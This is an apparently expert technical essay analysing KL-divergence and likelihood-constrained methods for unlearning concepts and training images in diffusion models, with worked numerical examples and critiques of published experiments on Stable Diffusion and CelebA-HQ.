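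But if the undesirable model never produces the safe output, with q_u = (0, 0.99, 0.01), the exclusion prevents p from producing it too. The solution becomes (0, 0.64, 0.36), and the harm rate rises from 40% to 64%. The formal assumption allows this case because some models lie within both supports, and ruling it out requires the stronger condition that the supports are equal.

So forbidding the model to leave the support of q_u doesn't help when q_u covers only bad behaviour, because all good behaviour lies outside that support. The restriction makes sense when q_u already gives some probability to everything useful that q does. Diffusion samplers that add Gaussian noise technically satisfy this condition, but the finite version of the flaw remains.

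Khalafi and colleagues rely on the same fact to argue that the limits are achievable. They reason that because q_u focuses on one concept, one can always build a p that puts most of its probability where q_u has little. This makes the limits easy to meet, whether or not p's outputs are any good.

### The pull toward junk

The table applies the formula for p_λ to q_u = (0.10, 0.89, 0.01) to show what happens as the limit gets stricter. The last column gives the limit b at which each λ is the right multiplier, except in the first row, where λ is right for any limit up to 0.72 nats.

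| λ | Safe | Harmful | Junk | D(p‖q_u) in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 40% | 10% | 0.72 |
| 0.15 | 57% | 30% | 13% | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 68% | 5% | 27% | 2.06 |
| 0.7 | 50% | 0.1% | 50% | 2.75 |
| 0.9 | 1% | under 0.1% | 99% | 4.53 |

The constraint works fairly well at first. By λ = 0.5 the harm rate has fallen from 40% to 5%, although junk has risen from 10% to 27%. The safe share peaks at 68% when λ is about 0.46. Beyond that, a stricter limit mostly replaces safe outputs with junk, because junk has the highest ratio of q to q_u.

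The result at a fixed weight λ depends heavily on how rarely q_u produces junk. If q_u = (0.10, 0.8999, 0.0001) and λ = 0.5, 97% of the output is junk and only 2% is safe. With the same q_u and a fixed limit of 1 nat instead, the base model is unchanged and the multiplier is zero.

If q_u never produces junk, any positive λ makes the Lagrangian minus infinity for every model that does. The best λ is therefore zero, and the best model is q. The constrained problem and its weighted-sum version both have value zero, so strong duality holds in this example even though the constraint doesn't change the best model.

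Continuous distributions behave similarly. If q and q_u are bell curves of equal width with centres μ and ν, then p_λ is a bell curve of the same width centred at

μ + (λ/(1−λ)) · (μ − ν)

At λ = 0.5, the solution is twice as far from ν as the base model. Khalafi and colleagues observe the same effect in an example with three bell-shaped clusters, where removing one cluster pushes away the other two, which they want to keep. For an image model, the wanted pictures would change because they resemble the unwanted ones.

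A concept is usually narrower than the base model, which makes the problem worse. Suppose both curves have the same centre but q_u is half as wide as q. At λ = 0.2, the solution is twice as wide as q. At λ = 0.25 and above, the formula no longer defines a distribution on an unbounded space, because its density doesn't fall off far from the centre. The paper assumes a bounded space, so a solution still exists. But for λ above 0.25, its density is highest at the edges, among the most extreme images the space allows.

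### Training in two alternating steps

Training alternates between the model and the multipliers, as in the reward problem. In the primal step, gradient descent reduces the Lagrangian at the current multipliers. In the dual step, the algorithm measures each divergence and updates its multiplier:

λ_i ← max( 0, λ_i + η · ( b_i − D(p‖q_u,i) ) )

Here η is a step size. In the three-output example with 1% junk and a limit of 1 nat, the base model starts 0.28 nats short of the limit, and λ rises from zero to about 0.15.

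The update keeps each multiplier from falling below zero but sets no upper limit, although the solution exists only when the multipliers sum to less than 1. With η = 0.02, the value used in the multi-concept experiment, a shortfall of 50 nats would raise a multiplier from 0 to 1 in one step. Khalafi and colleagues acknowledge that they have no convergence guarantee and no estimate of how many samples the method needs.

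### Estimating the divergence from scores

Both steps estimate the divergences from scores, using the weighted sum of squared differences from the background section:

D(p‖q_u) ≈ Σ_t w_t · E_p[ ‖ s_p(x_t, t) − s_u(x_t, t) ‖² ]

The x_t are the noisy images along p's denoising paths, and the weights w_t depend on the noise schedule. If the two networks give the same output at every step, the estimate is zero.

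Depending on the weights, this sum gives the divergence between the finished pictures or between the whole denoising paths. Problem RU concerns finished pictures, but the settings for the multi-concept experiment specify path-wise KL. The path-wise divergence is never smaller than the divergence between finished pictures, since a finished picture is only the last point of its path. An upper limit on the path-wise divergence therefore limits both. A lower limit on it does not guarantee that the finished pictures diverge as much, because two models can take very different paths to nearly the same pictures.

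The divergence also depends on how much noise the sampler adds. The path-wise weights contain 1/σ_t², where σ_t is the standard deviation of the fresh noise added at step t, so when σ_t is very small, even small gaps between the scores produce a huge divergence.

Khalafi and colleagues (2025) prove that the error of the formula for finished pictures shrinks in proportion to 1/T, where T is the number of denoising steps. But the proof assumes that the gap between the scores and the ratio between the two models' densities are both bounded. If the largest ratio is M, part of the error bound is proportional to M/T. When p produces something to which q_u assigns a density e⁵⁰⁰ times smaller than p does, the bound is useless at any realistic number of steps, and M is infinite if p produces anything outside the support of q_u.

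The undesirable model's score may also be unreliable on unfamiliar images. Training penalises errors in the score only where noised training examples fall, but the estimate evaluates s_u on p's images. If q_u learned only from violent scenes, its training did not determine its score near a slightly noised image of a teapot. The network still returns some vector there, so the estimate is finite even when the true divergence is infinite, and it may be too high or too low. The problem is smaller at high noise levels, because noised teapots and noised violent scenes look much alike.

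When q_u is a general image generator with a different prompt, the network has at least been trained on images of teapots, but rarely with a prompt for violence, so its score for that combination is still partly extrapolated.

Sampling adds another error. Suppose one output in a thousand accounts for nearly all of the divergence. A batch of eight pictures would include such an output less than 1% of the time. Most batches would make the model look too close to q_u and raise the multiplier, while an occasional batch would make it look far enough away and lower the multiplier sharply. Training might then reduce harm more than the exact solution would, because the estimates rarely include the output that satisfies the constraint.

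### Limits or fixed weights

Most unlearning methods add the two goals together with a weight chosen by hand. In theory, suitable weights give the same solution as any limits that can be met. Khalafi and colleagues prefer limits because a required separation is easier to interpret than a weight, a weight doesn't directly specify how much unlearning will occur, and tuning weights by hand is impractical when there are many concepts.

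The last of these is the most convincing. Suppose the base model draws a golden retriever 40% of the time, a German shepherd 10% and some other dog 50%. One undesirable model draws 80% retrievers and the other draws 80% shepherds, with the remaining 20% split evenly in each case. The base model is 0.53 nats from the retriever model and 1.15 nats from the shepherd model. With a limit of 1 nat for both, only the retriever constraint needs a positive multiplier:

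| | Other dogs | Retrievers | Shepherds | D(p‖q) in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 50% | 40% | 10% | 0 |
| Separate multipliers (0.26 and 0) | 68.2% | 24.1% | 7.7% | 0.069 |
| Equal multipliers (0.18 each) | 68.9% | 27.8% | 3.3% | 0.083 |

Both trained models meet both limits. The one trained with equal multipliers ends up 20% further from the base model than the other, because equal multipliers also push against shepherds, which were already far enough away.

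However, the model with equal multipliers generates slightly fewer unwanted dogs in total, 31.1% compared with 31.8% for the constrained solution. The constrained solution makes the smallest change that meets the limits, so it may not be the better model at avoiding unwanted outputs.

The claim about interpretability is weaker, because a limit in nats sets a requirement on divergence rather than behaviour. In the three-output example, a limit of 1 nat corresponds to a harm rate of 30% or 40%, depending on how often q_u produces junk.

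Other researchers have adopted constraints for computational reasons. Wu (2025), in *Erasing Undesirable Influence in Diffusion Models*, started with one optimisation nested inside another and found that the inner one could get stuck. Rewriting the two as a single constrained problem allowed ordinary gradient methods to handle erasure and preservation together.

### The multi-concept experiment

Khalafi and colleagues tested the reverse KL method on Stable Diffusion v1.4. Each test has one prompt to retain and several to unlearn. In their example, the retained prompt is "a photo of a dog", and the unwanted ones are a golden retriever, a German shepherd and a brown dog. Ideally, the model would still draw dogs of other kinds.

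They skipped the primal step. The formula already gives the best model for any multipliers, so instead of training a network they combined the existing scores:

s = ( s_q − Σ λ_i s_u,i ) / (1 − Λ)

The algorithm samples with this combined score, estimates the divergences and updates the multipliers. The runs used batches of eight pictures, ten denoising steps and 75 epochs. One could later fine-tune a network to reproduce the result.

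The combined score is only an approximation, because adding noise to p_λ and then taking its score gives a different result from combining the scores of separately noised models. Khalafi and colleagues called such a combination a surrogate in their 2025 paper, where they multiplied models together. The path-wise formula remains valid for the surrogate, but the pictures the surrogate generates don't follow p_λ exactly.

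To set the limits, they estimated the base model's divergence from each unwanted concept, averaged these estimates and multiplied the average by a factor between 2 and 15. This largely prevents the worst outcome from the previous section. The base model can't meet all the limits, because at least one of its divergences is no higher than the average and every limit is at least twice the average. If its divergence from a concept is already more than twice the average, the limit for that concept may still have no effect at the lower factors. The method also requires the initial estimates to be finite.

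In the three-output example, doubling the initial divergence makes the constraint take effect even when q_u produces junk only once in 10,000 outputs. The harm rate falls to 26%, and the junk rate rises to 24%. When q_u produces junk 1% of the time, doubling brings both rates to 18%. With that same q_u, five times the initial divergence gives a model that is almost never harmful but produces junk 78% of the time. A high factor therefore isn't automatically a safe choice, though the example can't show which factor suits an image generator, where much larger divergences are possible.

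For comparison, they gave all concepts the same fixed multiplier and varied it so that the multipliers' sum ranged from 0 to 0.95. They plotted each model's divergence from the base model against two measures of unlearning. The first was the model's smallest divergence from any unwanted concept. The second was the highest CLIP score for any unwanted concept, where CLIP is a network that scores how well a picture matches a text.

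On both measures, the constrained models stayed closer to the base model for the same amount of unlearning. This supports the claim in Khalafi and colleagues' conference abstract that the KL-constrained method achieves a better trade-off than fixed weights.

The first comparison provides limited evidence, because the constrained solution is by definition the closest to the base model among all models with a given minimum divergence from the unwanted concepts. Equal weights could at best tie with it, so a win confirms only that the algorithm finds roughly the right multipliers. The CLIP result is better evidence, because the algorithm doesn't optimise CLIP scores.

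### The gap between the target and a real network

The theory describes the best distribution among all distributions, but a real network can represent only some of them. Khalafi and colleagues extend strong duality to diffusion models by assuming that the network can produce any distribution the problem might require. They call the remaining discrepancy a parametrisation gap.

They expect the gap to be small if the target is a smooth modification of the base model and the wanted and unwanted concepts are well separated. They expect it to be larger if the limits are strict, the concepts are closely entangled, the target requires a sharp drop in density, or the training method adjusts only a small set of added weights. Dogs and golden retrievers are fairly entangled, since every picture of a golden retriever is also a picture of a dog.

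The paper also lists signs of a large gap. The model might keep violating the constraints, or the multipliers might oscillate or level off. Unlearning might stop improving as the limits get stricter, or the pictures the model should retain might deteriorate badly.

A model can meet a constraint without reducing harm and show none of these signs. In the extreme case, the model satisfies the limit from the start, the multiplier settles at zero, and the retained pictures are perfect because the model has not changed, so training counts as a success by these criteria.

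### What the measurements can miss

KL divergence, one of the two kinds of measure in the experiment, can't reveal this problem. The divergence from the unwanted concepts is misleading, and the divergence from the base model would be close to zero, which normally counts as a good result.

CLIP would detect the simplest version, in which the model still draws golden retrievers as often as before, because the pictures would still match that description and the score would stay high. CLIP is less useful for detecting junk. A blank or garbled picture also matches "a golden retriever" poorly, so a model that replaces retrievers with junk would appear to have unlearned them. The divergence from the base model might not reveal this either, since in the three-output example a model that produces only junk is just ln 10 ≈ 2.3 nats from the base model. A CLIP score for the retained prompt or a measure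 of image quality would help, but Khalafi and colleagues report neither for this experiment.

The most direct check is to measure the harm rate before and after training, using human raters or a classifier that wasn't used in training. If 300 randomly sampled outputs are all harmless, the true harm rate is below 1% with about 95% confidence. The raters should count useless outputs separately, so that a model isn't judged safe just because its outputs are useless.

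Developers can also check whether a few outputs account for most of the divergence. They can compute how much each sampled output contributes to the estimate, then find the share due to the 1% with the largest contributions. In the earlier example of a model that copies q_u 99% of the time and otherwise produces one very unlikely string, that 1% accounts for practically all of the 4.9 nats. When the share is that high, the other 99% of outputs may be no different from those of the undesirable model.

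A low share doesn't rule out the problem. When q_u produces junk once in 10,000 outputs, the base model in the three-output example is 1.17 nats away, and the most extreme 1% of its outputs contribute only 6% of that. The most extreme 10%, which are all junk, contribute 59%. It therefore helps to repeat the calculation for several percentages and look at the outputs that contribute most. The sample also has to be far larger than a training batch, since a batch of eight pictures will usually contain none of the top 1%.

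## Forward KL constraints and the removal of training images

The reverse KL method needs a diffusion model of the behaviour to avoid, because it compares that model's scores with those of the trained model. Someone who wants a photograph removed from an image generator usually has only the photograph. For such cases Khalafi and colleagues reverse both divergences, in a problem they label FU:

minimise D(q‖p) subject to D(q_u,i‖p) ≥ b_i for i = 1, …, m

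These divergences average over the outputs of q and q_u,i, so they require only samples from those distributions. Here q is the distribution of the training data, and each q_u,i covers one or more training images to remove. *Data Unlearning in Diffusion Models* (Alberti, Hasanaliyev and colleagues, 2025) calls removing such images data unlearning. Ideally, the resulting model behaves as if developers had retrained it from scratch without them.

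### Subtracting instead of dividing

In the Lagrangian, only the logarithm of p depends on the model:

L(p, λ) = constant − Σ_x ( q(x) − Σ λ_i q_u,i(x) ) · log p(x)

If the bracket is never negative, rescaling it to sum to one gives a distribution p_λ, and the Lagrangian equals another constant plus (1 − Σ λ_i) · D(p_λ‖p). The best model is therefore

p_λ = ( q − Σ λ_i q_u,i ) / ( 1 − Σ λ_i )

If the bracket is negative for some output, the Lagrangian falls to minus infinity as p(x) approaches zero there. The optimal multipliers must therefore satisfy Σ λ_i q_u,i(x) ≤ q(x) for every x. Strong duality holds by the same argument as for reverse KL.

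Suppose q is uniform over n training images and q_u is uniform over k of them. At λ = k/n, the subtraction removes those k images and leaves the others equally likely, which is the distribution a model retrained without them would learn. But D(q‖p) is infinite for that distribution, because q still includes the removed images. The solution gets closer to it as the limit b rises but never reaches it. Khalafi and colleagues also exclude it by assuming that every candidate p covers q and all the q_u,i.

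The three-output example shows how subtraction differs from division. With q = (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) and q_u = (0.10, 0.89, 0.01) for safe, harmful and junk outputs, the solutions are:

| b in nats | λ | Safe | Harmful | Junk | D(q‖p) in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| up to 0.53 | 0 | 50% | 40% | 10% | 0 |
| 1 | 0.26 | 64% | 23% | 13% | 0.07 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 77% | 7% | 16% | 0.42 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 82% | 0.2% | 17% | 1.73 |

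Safe outputs stay nearly five times as common as junk, as in the base model, whereas strict reverse KL limits made almost all outputs junk. The result also hardly depends on how rarely q_u produces junk. With q_u = (0.10, 0.90, 0), a reverse KL limit left the base model unchanged at a harm rate of 40%, while a forward KL limit of 1 nat lowers the rate to 24%.

### Dropping one image out of a thousand

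Li and colleagues proved that forward KL becomes infinite when a model assigns zero probability to any part of the unwanted distribution. If q_u generates 1,000 harmful images equally often and p generates only 999 of them, p satisfies any finite minimum on this divergence even though its harm rate is 100%.

The objective rules out any model that drops an image q also produces, because D(q‖p) is then infinite too. A model could still make one image extremely unlikely instead of impossible, so the case of finite divergence matters more.

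Suppose 10% of q's outputs are harmful, spread evenly over the 1,000 images, and b is 5 nats. The base model q is already ln 10 ≈ 2.3 nats from q_u, so p must add another 2.7. It can make all the images rarer, until together they make up e⁻⁵ ≈ 0.67% of its output, which puts D(q‖p) at 0.18 nats. Or it can leave 999 images alone and lower the probability of the last one to about e⁻²⁷⁰⁷, which puts D(q‖p) at 0.27 nats and leaves the harm rate at almost 10%. Minimizing D(q‖p) therefore selects the first model, which is safer.

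The difference comes entirely from how much probability each change frees. Because q gives every harmful image a tenth of the probability that q_u does, each extra nat of D(q_u‖p) adds 0.1 nats to D(q‖p), whichever images are made rarer. Both changes therefore add 0.27 nats. But making all the harmful images rarer also frees 9.3 percentage points of probability for harmless outputs, which lowers D(q‖p) by 0.09 nats.

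This margin is not large, and it shrinks as the share of harmful outputs falls. If they made up 0.1% of q and p had to add the same 2.7 nats, the margin would be about 0.0009 nats, which imperfect training could easily miss. A separate constraint for each image is safer. If q_u,i is a single image x_i, then D(q_u,i‖p) = −ln p(x_i), so the limit requires p(x_i) ≤ e^(−b_i), and suppressing one image doesn't help meet the limit on another.

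### When the objective offers no protection

The objective protects against dropped outputs only if q can produce everything in q_u. Data unlearning satisfies this condition because the unwanted images come from the training data. But suppose developers collect 1,000 violent pictures from elsewhere, and q can produce all but one of them. Then D(q_u‖q) is infinite, so the base model already meets any limit and the solution is p = q. The formula gives the same answer because q − λq_u is negative at the missing picture for every positive λ, so λ must be zero.

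A picture that q almost never produces has a similar effect. If q gives one of the 1,000 pictures a probability of e⁻⁵⁰⁰⁰, that picture alone adds about 5 nats to the divergence. An extra example in the collection of unwanted images can therefore make the forward KL constraint useless, as an extra output in the base model could under reverse KL.

Another weakness of separate limits is that they apply only to exact images, so a model could meet the limit on a photograph by producing a slightly brighter copy instead. The exact solution would give the freed probability to the images that q contains, but for one image in 30,000, giving that probability to the copy adds only about 0.00003 nats to D(q‖p).

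### Score matching with a minus sign

For diffusion models, the forward KL between denoising paths is the usual training loss plus a constant. Khalafi and colleagues therefore train on

E_q ‖s_p − target‖² − Σ λ_i · E_{q_u,i} ‖s_p − target‖²

The target is the direction from the noisy image to the clean one, scaled for the noise level. The network learns to denoise samples of q accurately and unwanted images inaccurately.

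At a given noisy image x, the loss contains ‖s_p(x)‖² multiplied by q_t(x) − Σ λ_i q_u,i,t(x), where the subscript t marks densities after adding noise. If this coefficient is positive, the output that minimizes the loss is exactly the score of the noised p_λ. Noising a difference of distributions gives the difference of the noised distributions, so forward KL avoids the approximation that the reverse KL method makes when combining scores. If the coefficient is negative, the network can lower the loss without limit by making its output larger.

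When one image in 30,000 is unwanted, the ratio of q_t to q_u,t is about 1/30,000 near a lightly noised copy of it. Any larger weight makes the loss unbounded there. With heavy noise, all the images look much alike, so larger weights don't cause this problem.

Leghettas and Püschel (2026) point out in *BEND* that the loss in NegGrad, an older method that uses only the subtracted term, has no lower bound. Alberti and colleagues observed that under NegGrad the model's noise predictions grow and the model eventually forgets the images it should keep.

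### Subtracted importance sampled scores

Alberti and colleagues start from an identity. If L denotes the average denoising loss over a set of images, then

L_kept = n/(n − k) · L_all − k/(n − k) · L_unwanted

Up to a constant factor, this is the forward KL Lagrangian with λ = k/n. Minimising it exactly would give the retrained model. To speed up forgetting, they multiply the subtracted term by 1 + s, with s > 0, which makes its weight too large for the loss to stay bounded. They control this by rescaling that term's gradient to about 10% of the other term's. They prove that sufficiently small steps with this rescaling still reduce the loss on the kept images, but acknowledge that they have no theoretical guarantee of forgetting.

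The SISS (subtracted importance sampled scores) method also halves the number of network evaluations. It draws each noisy image from an equal mixture of noised training and unwanted images, then reweights the two loss terms to correct for the mixture.

The method was tested on a diffusion model trained on CelebA-HQ, a collection of 30,000 celebrity faces. Six faces were removed one at a time, with 60 training steps each. Forgetting was measured by adding noise to the unwanted face, having the model denoise it, and comparing the result with the original using SSCD, a similarity score from a network built to detect copied images.

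| Method | FID (lower is better) | SSCD (lower means more forgetting) |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 30.3 | 0.87 |
| Fine-tuning on kept images only | 19.6 | 0.87 |
| SISS | 25.1 | 0.36 |
| SISS without importance sampling | 20.1 | 0.32 |
| EraseDiff | 117.8 | 0.19 |
| NegGrad | 334.3 | 0.02 |

Fine-tuning on kept images has the right optimum, but it rarely updates the network near the unwanted face, so 60 training steps changed nothing there. NegGrad got the best forgetting score because it destroyed the model. EraseDiff, from Wu's paper, trains the network to predict random noise for unwanted images. This keeps the loss bounded, but image quality fell sharply.

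Alberti and colleagues used SISS to stop Stable Diffusion from reproducing memorised images for nearly 90% of 45 prompts. SISS needs examples of both kept and unwanted images for each prompt, which developers can't always obtain. *Finding DoRI* (2025), a study of memorised images, could not apply it to 9 of 112 images for this reason. The method in *Unlearning in Diffusion models under Data Constraints* (2025) needs only the unwanted images as data, but it also requires several trained versions of the model.

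### The CelebA-HQ experiment

Khalafi and colleagues modified the version of SISS without importance sampling so that each unwanted image has its own multiplier. They removed three randomly chosen faces at once from the CelebA-HQ model and compared the result with a version that gave all three the same fixed weight. To measure forgetting, they added noise to the faces up to step 200 of 1,000, denoised them, and took the highest SSCD among the three. They measured retention by the kernel inception distance (KID), which, like FID, measures statistical mismatch between sets of images.

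The constrained model had a lower KID at the same maximum SSCD. Training gave larger weights to the faces that were harder to forget. The lower KID is good evidence for separate weights, since the algorithm optimises neither SSCD nor KID, but the result comes from only three faces.

The experiment follows the theory less closely than it appears to. The limits ranged from 0.0025 to 0.03, which can't be divergences in nats. A model that produces each of the 30,000 training images equally often is ln 30,000 ≈ 10.3 nats from any one of them, so it would meet all these limits without further training. The limits are presumably on the average denoising error. Khalafi and colleagues give the fixed weights as 0.05 to 0.5 in one place and 0.01 to 0.05 in another. Even 0.01 is 300 times the weight of 1/30,000 at which the loss for a single image becomes unbounded.

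The fixed-weight runs therefore have no ideal solution to converge to, and how much they forget depends on when training stops. With the constraint, the multiplier falls once the denoising error on an unwanted image exceeds its limit, which weakens the push to increase the error further. The duality theory doesn't describe this benefit, and the limit no longer corresponds to a known divergence.

### Deleted images that come back

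In practice, removal requests arrive over time. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) removed up to 300 CelebA-HQ faces one after another from the same model in *Mitigating Sequential Reappearance in Diffusion Data-Point Unlearning*. They counted a face as forgotten when its SSCD similarity score was below 0.7, and checked it again after the last deletion.

Averaged over three runs of 300 deletions, the forward KL method forgot more than SISS at first, with an SSCD of 0.22 immediately after each deletion compared with 0.29. But its FID was worse, at 33 compared with 22. By the end, 19% of the forgotten faces had returned, compared with 8% for SISS. That 19% is the average of one run in which 56% returned and two in which under 2% did. The rate also varied with the choice of faces, at 34%, 1% and 13% for three different sets of 200.

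Each deletion in this test applied only to the current face, so nothing kept earlier faces below their limits. Khalafi and colleagues' experiment could not reveal this problem because it kept all three limits in force throughout.

Kim and colleagues also found that faces were more likely to return if the model could still easily denoise a slightly altered version of them. Limits on exact images allow this because the error on the photograph can be high while the error on a near-copy stays low. Training SISS for longer lowered the SSCD immediately after deletion to 0.07, but 31% of the faces returned, compared with 10% in a standard run.

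At every step, the remedy searches for the nearby version of the image that the model denoises most easily and trains against that version instead of the original. In a run of 200 deletions, it cut the share of faces that returned under the forward KL method from 34% to 4.5%. With SISS, the search nearly quadruples the time per deletion.

### Replacing the subtracted term

Other recent methods avoid subtraction by giving the model something else to produce. *ReTrack* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2025) adds noise to an unwanted image and trains the model to denoise it towards the most similar kept images. Before the loss is simplified to use only the nearest images, it has the same optimum as training on the kept data, and it can't fall below zero. On ten CelebA-HQ faces, ReTrack reached an SSCD of 0.41, compared with 0.50 for SISS, with slightly better image quality.

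A model can still produce a near-copy when the loss is bounded. Leghettas and Püschel examined 48 images that Stable Diffusion had memorised and found that ReTrack almost always steers the model towards a single kept image, the one closest to the unwanted image. For 10 of the 48, the kept image was similar enough to the unwanted one to count as a copy under a common SSCD threshold of 0.5.

They steer towards the average of the kept images instead. An average is blurry, so their loss largely ignores fine detail and leaves the model to fill it in. They remove all 48 images from one model, and stop training against each image once its similarity falls to a set level, resuming if the similarity rises again. This has much the same effect as separate multipliers. The final SSCD was 0.084, compared with 0.094 for ReTrack trained the same way, and the image quality score was 0.81, compared with 0.64.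 With both methods, the images matched their prompts less well than before.

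## Limiting the likelihood or probability of harmful outputs directly

Both KL methods demand a minimum divergence from the undesirable model, and outputs that have nothing to do with harm can supply it. The third problem that Khalafi and colleagues propose, which they label LU, sets a maximum instead. It limits how probable the trained model's outputs are, on average, under the undesirable model:

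minimise D(p‖q) subject to E_p[q_u] ≤ ε

One can estimate this average by drawing outputs from p and averaging the probabilities that q_u assigns to them. An output contributes more the more likely it is under q_u, and contributes zero if q_u never produces it.

### Why rare outputs no longer satisfy the constraint

Problem LU is the reward problem from the background section with −q_u as the reward, so the solution has the same form:

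p_λ ∝ q · exp(−λ · q_u)

With several concepts, the exponent becomes −Σ λ_i q_u,i. The average E_p[q_u] is linear in p, so the acceptable models form a convex set, and strong duality follows from standard theory. The multipliers can also take any positive values, whereas the reverse KL solution fails once its multipliers sum to 1.

With finitely many outputs, the factor exp(−λ · q_u) lies between e^(−λ) and 1. It equals 1 for an output that q_u never produces, so that output gains probability only when the distribution is rescaled to sum to one. The corresponding factor in the reverse KL solution is a power of q/q_u, which has no upper bound.

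In the three-output example, with q = (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) and λ = 3, the solution hardly depends on how rarely q_u produces junk:

| q_u (safe, harmful, junk) | Safe | Harmful | Junk |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.10, 0.89, 0.01) | 74.8% | 5.6% | 19.6% |
| (0.10, 0.8999, 0.0001) | 74.5% | 5.4% | 20.1% |
| (0.10, 0.90, 0) | 74.5% | 5.4% | 20.1% |

For the first two of these undesirable models, the reverse KL solution at λ = 0.5 was 27% junk and 97% junk.

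The model that copies q_u 99% of the time and otherwise produces one nearly impossible string also loses its advantage. It was 4.9 nats from q_u, but its average likelihood is 99% of q_u's, because changing 1% of the outputs lowers the average by only 1%.

Unlike a minimum divergence, this limit can cap the harm rate. If q_u gives every harmful output a probability of at least t, harmful outputs contribute at least t times the harm rate to the average, so the harm rate is at most ε/t. In the first row of the table, the average is 0.127 and t is 0.89, which caps the harm rate at 14%, and the actual rate is 5.6%.

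A very strict limit still favours junk, because q_u gives safe outputs a probability of 10% and junk only 1%:

| λ | ε | Safe | Harmful | Junk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.41 or more | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| 1 | 0.27 | 63% | 23% | 14% |
| 3 | 0.13 | 75% | 6% | 20% |
| 10 | 0.07 | 67% | under 0.1% | 33% |
| 30 | 0.03 | 25% | under 0.1% | 75% |

But the safe share falls little until the harm is nearly gone. At a harm rate of 0.1%, problem LU leaves 71% of the output safe, compared with 47% under reverse KL.

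### From likelihood to the probability of a concept

Raw likelihood is awkward for images because two ordinary pictures can easily differ by hundreds of nats in log-density, so a few pictures with very high density would dominate the average. Khalafi and colleagues instead divide a picture's density under the generator with the unwanted prompt by its density under the pretrained model, which for Stable Diffusion is the generator without any prompt.

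Bayes' rule explains what this ratio measures. If c is the concept, then

q(x given c) / q(x) = P(c given x) / P(c)

P(c) is the same for every picture, so the ratio is proportional to the probability that picture x shows the concept. The constraint therefore roughly limits how often the trained model produces pictures of the concept, using the image generator as the classifier.

To estimate the ratio, the algorithm adds many levels of noise to a finished picture and denoises it with and without the prompt "horse". If the prompt makes the denoising more accurate, the picture probably shows a horse. Half the weighted sum of the differences in squared error approximates the logarithm of the ratio. Training then penalizes each picture by its estimated ratio, as in ordinary fine-tuning against a reward.

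Exponentiating the logarithm magnifies any error in it. An error of 3 nats, for example, changes the ratio by a factor of 20.

### The cluster and cowboy experiments

In the first test, a small diffusion model was trained on three bell-shaped clusters of points, and the task was to remove one. The test compared LU with concept erasing, an older technique whose target has the same form as the reverse KL solution. When both models assigned the same average likelihood to the removed cluster, the LU model stayed closer to the two clusters it was meant to keep.

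The formulas predict this. Far from the removed cluster, q_u is almost zero, so exp(−λ · q_u) is almost 1 and the other clusters stay where they are. The reverse KL solution, by contrast, pushes them away.

The second test used a compressed version of Stable Diffusion v1.4, which had to keep generating cowboys but stop generating horses. Khalafi and colleagues trained small added weights in the layers that connect the text to the image. They measured retention by the KL divergence from the pretrained model and by KID against 1,000 of the pretrained model's images with low estimated likelihoods and CLIP scores for "horse". On both measures, the LU models changed less than the concept-erasing models at the same likelihood of horses.

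That comparison somewhat favours LU because, unlike concept erasing, it controls the likelihood directly. The more serious weakness is that training on Stable Diffusion was unstable. Khalafi and colleagues report that the loss sometimes diverged, and they plotted only the runs that converged. The curves therefore show only what the method achieves when training works, and a developer would have to allow for failed runs. In the cluster test, however, training reliably met every limit.

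The Stable Diffusion limits were 0.70 to 0.95 times the pretrained model's average. If the estimated ratio were proportional to the probability of a horse, even the strictest limit would only require horses to appear 30% less often. The published samples show more thorough removal, so the estimates may not behave like calibrated probabilities.

### Harmful outputs that the undesirable model rarely produces

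Problem LU removes the credit for unusual harmless outputs, but it also ignores unusual harmful ones. Split the harmful output in the example into two kinds, A and B, each with probability 0.2 under the base model. Suppose the undesirable model produces A 88% of the time and B only 1% of the time, with 10% safe outputs and 1% junk. At λ = 3 the solution is

| | Safe | Harmful A | Harmful B | Junk |
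|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 50% | 20% | 20% | 10% |
| LU solution | 55% | 2% | 29% | 14% |

The average likelihood falls by two thirds, but the harm rate falls only from 40% to 31%, and harmful output B becomes more common. The cap of ε/t doesn't help here because t is now 0.01.

Dividing by q doesn't fix this problem, because the constraint still covers only what q_u represents well. The ratio q_u/q is 0.05 for harmful output B and 0.2 for safe outputs, so B scores as less harmful than the safe outputs. If q_u is an image generator with the prompt "a bloody battle", the ratio may also be low for other kinds of violence, such as a beating with no blood.

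### Limiting the harm rate itself

If developers can recognise harmful outputs, they don't need an undesirable model. They can limit the probability of the harmful set directly:

minimise D(p‖q) subject to P_p(harmful) ≤ h

The exact version of the data-processing inequality, applied to p and q, gives the solution. Its D_harmful and D_harmless terms are zero if p keeps the base model's relative probabilities within each category. The closest model therefore scales the probabilities of all harmful outputs down by one factor and those of all harmless outputs up by another.

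For q = (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) and a limit of 5%, the solution is about (0.79, 0.05, 0.16), at a cost of

0.05 · ln(0.05/0.4) + 0.95 · ln(0.95/0.6) ≈ 0.33 nats

Safe outputs remain five times as common as junk, as in the base model, and this holds at every limit.

At a limit of 0%, the solution is the base model conditioned on producing a harmless output, which is about (0.83, 0, 0.17). Its divergence from the base model is −ln 0.6 ≈ 0.51 nats. More generally, if the base model's output is harmless with probability a, removing all harm requires a divergence of −ln a nats. For a base model with a harm rate of 1%, that is only 0.01 nats.

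A limit above zero corresponds to a finite penalty on harmful outputs (2.54 in the 5% case). A limit of zero would need an infinite penalty, since a finite one never removes an output completely. *Traversing the Satisfaction-Diversity Frontier in Text-to-Image Diffusion* (Zhai, Kasa and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for image generators that must reach a minimum reward, restricting the base model to acceptable images gives the unique model closest to the base.

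The harm rate is also easy to estimate. Each sampled output counts as 0 or 1, so no single output can dominate the estimate, as one can when estimating a KL divergence.

### Generation with distributional control

Researchers applied this idea to language models well before the work on diffusion unlearning. In *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020) looked for the distribution that produces certain features at chosen rates while staying as close as possible to a pretrained model. For example, every text might have to be about sports and half might have to mention a woman. They called a requirement on every text "pointwise" and a requirement on overall rates "distributional".

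The solution multiplies the base model by exp(Σ λ_i φ_i), where φ_i(x) is 1 if text x has feature i and 0 otherwise. If all the requirements are pointwise, the solution is the base model restricted to texts that meet them. This method generalises the maximum entropy principle, which E. T. Jaynes formulated in 1957.

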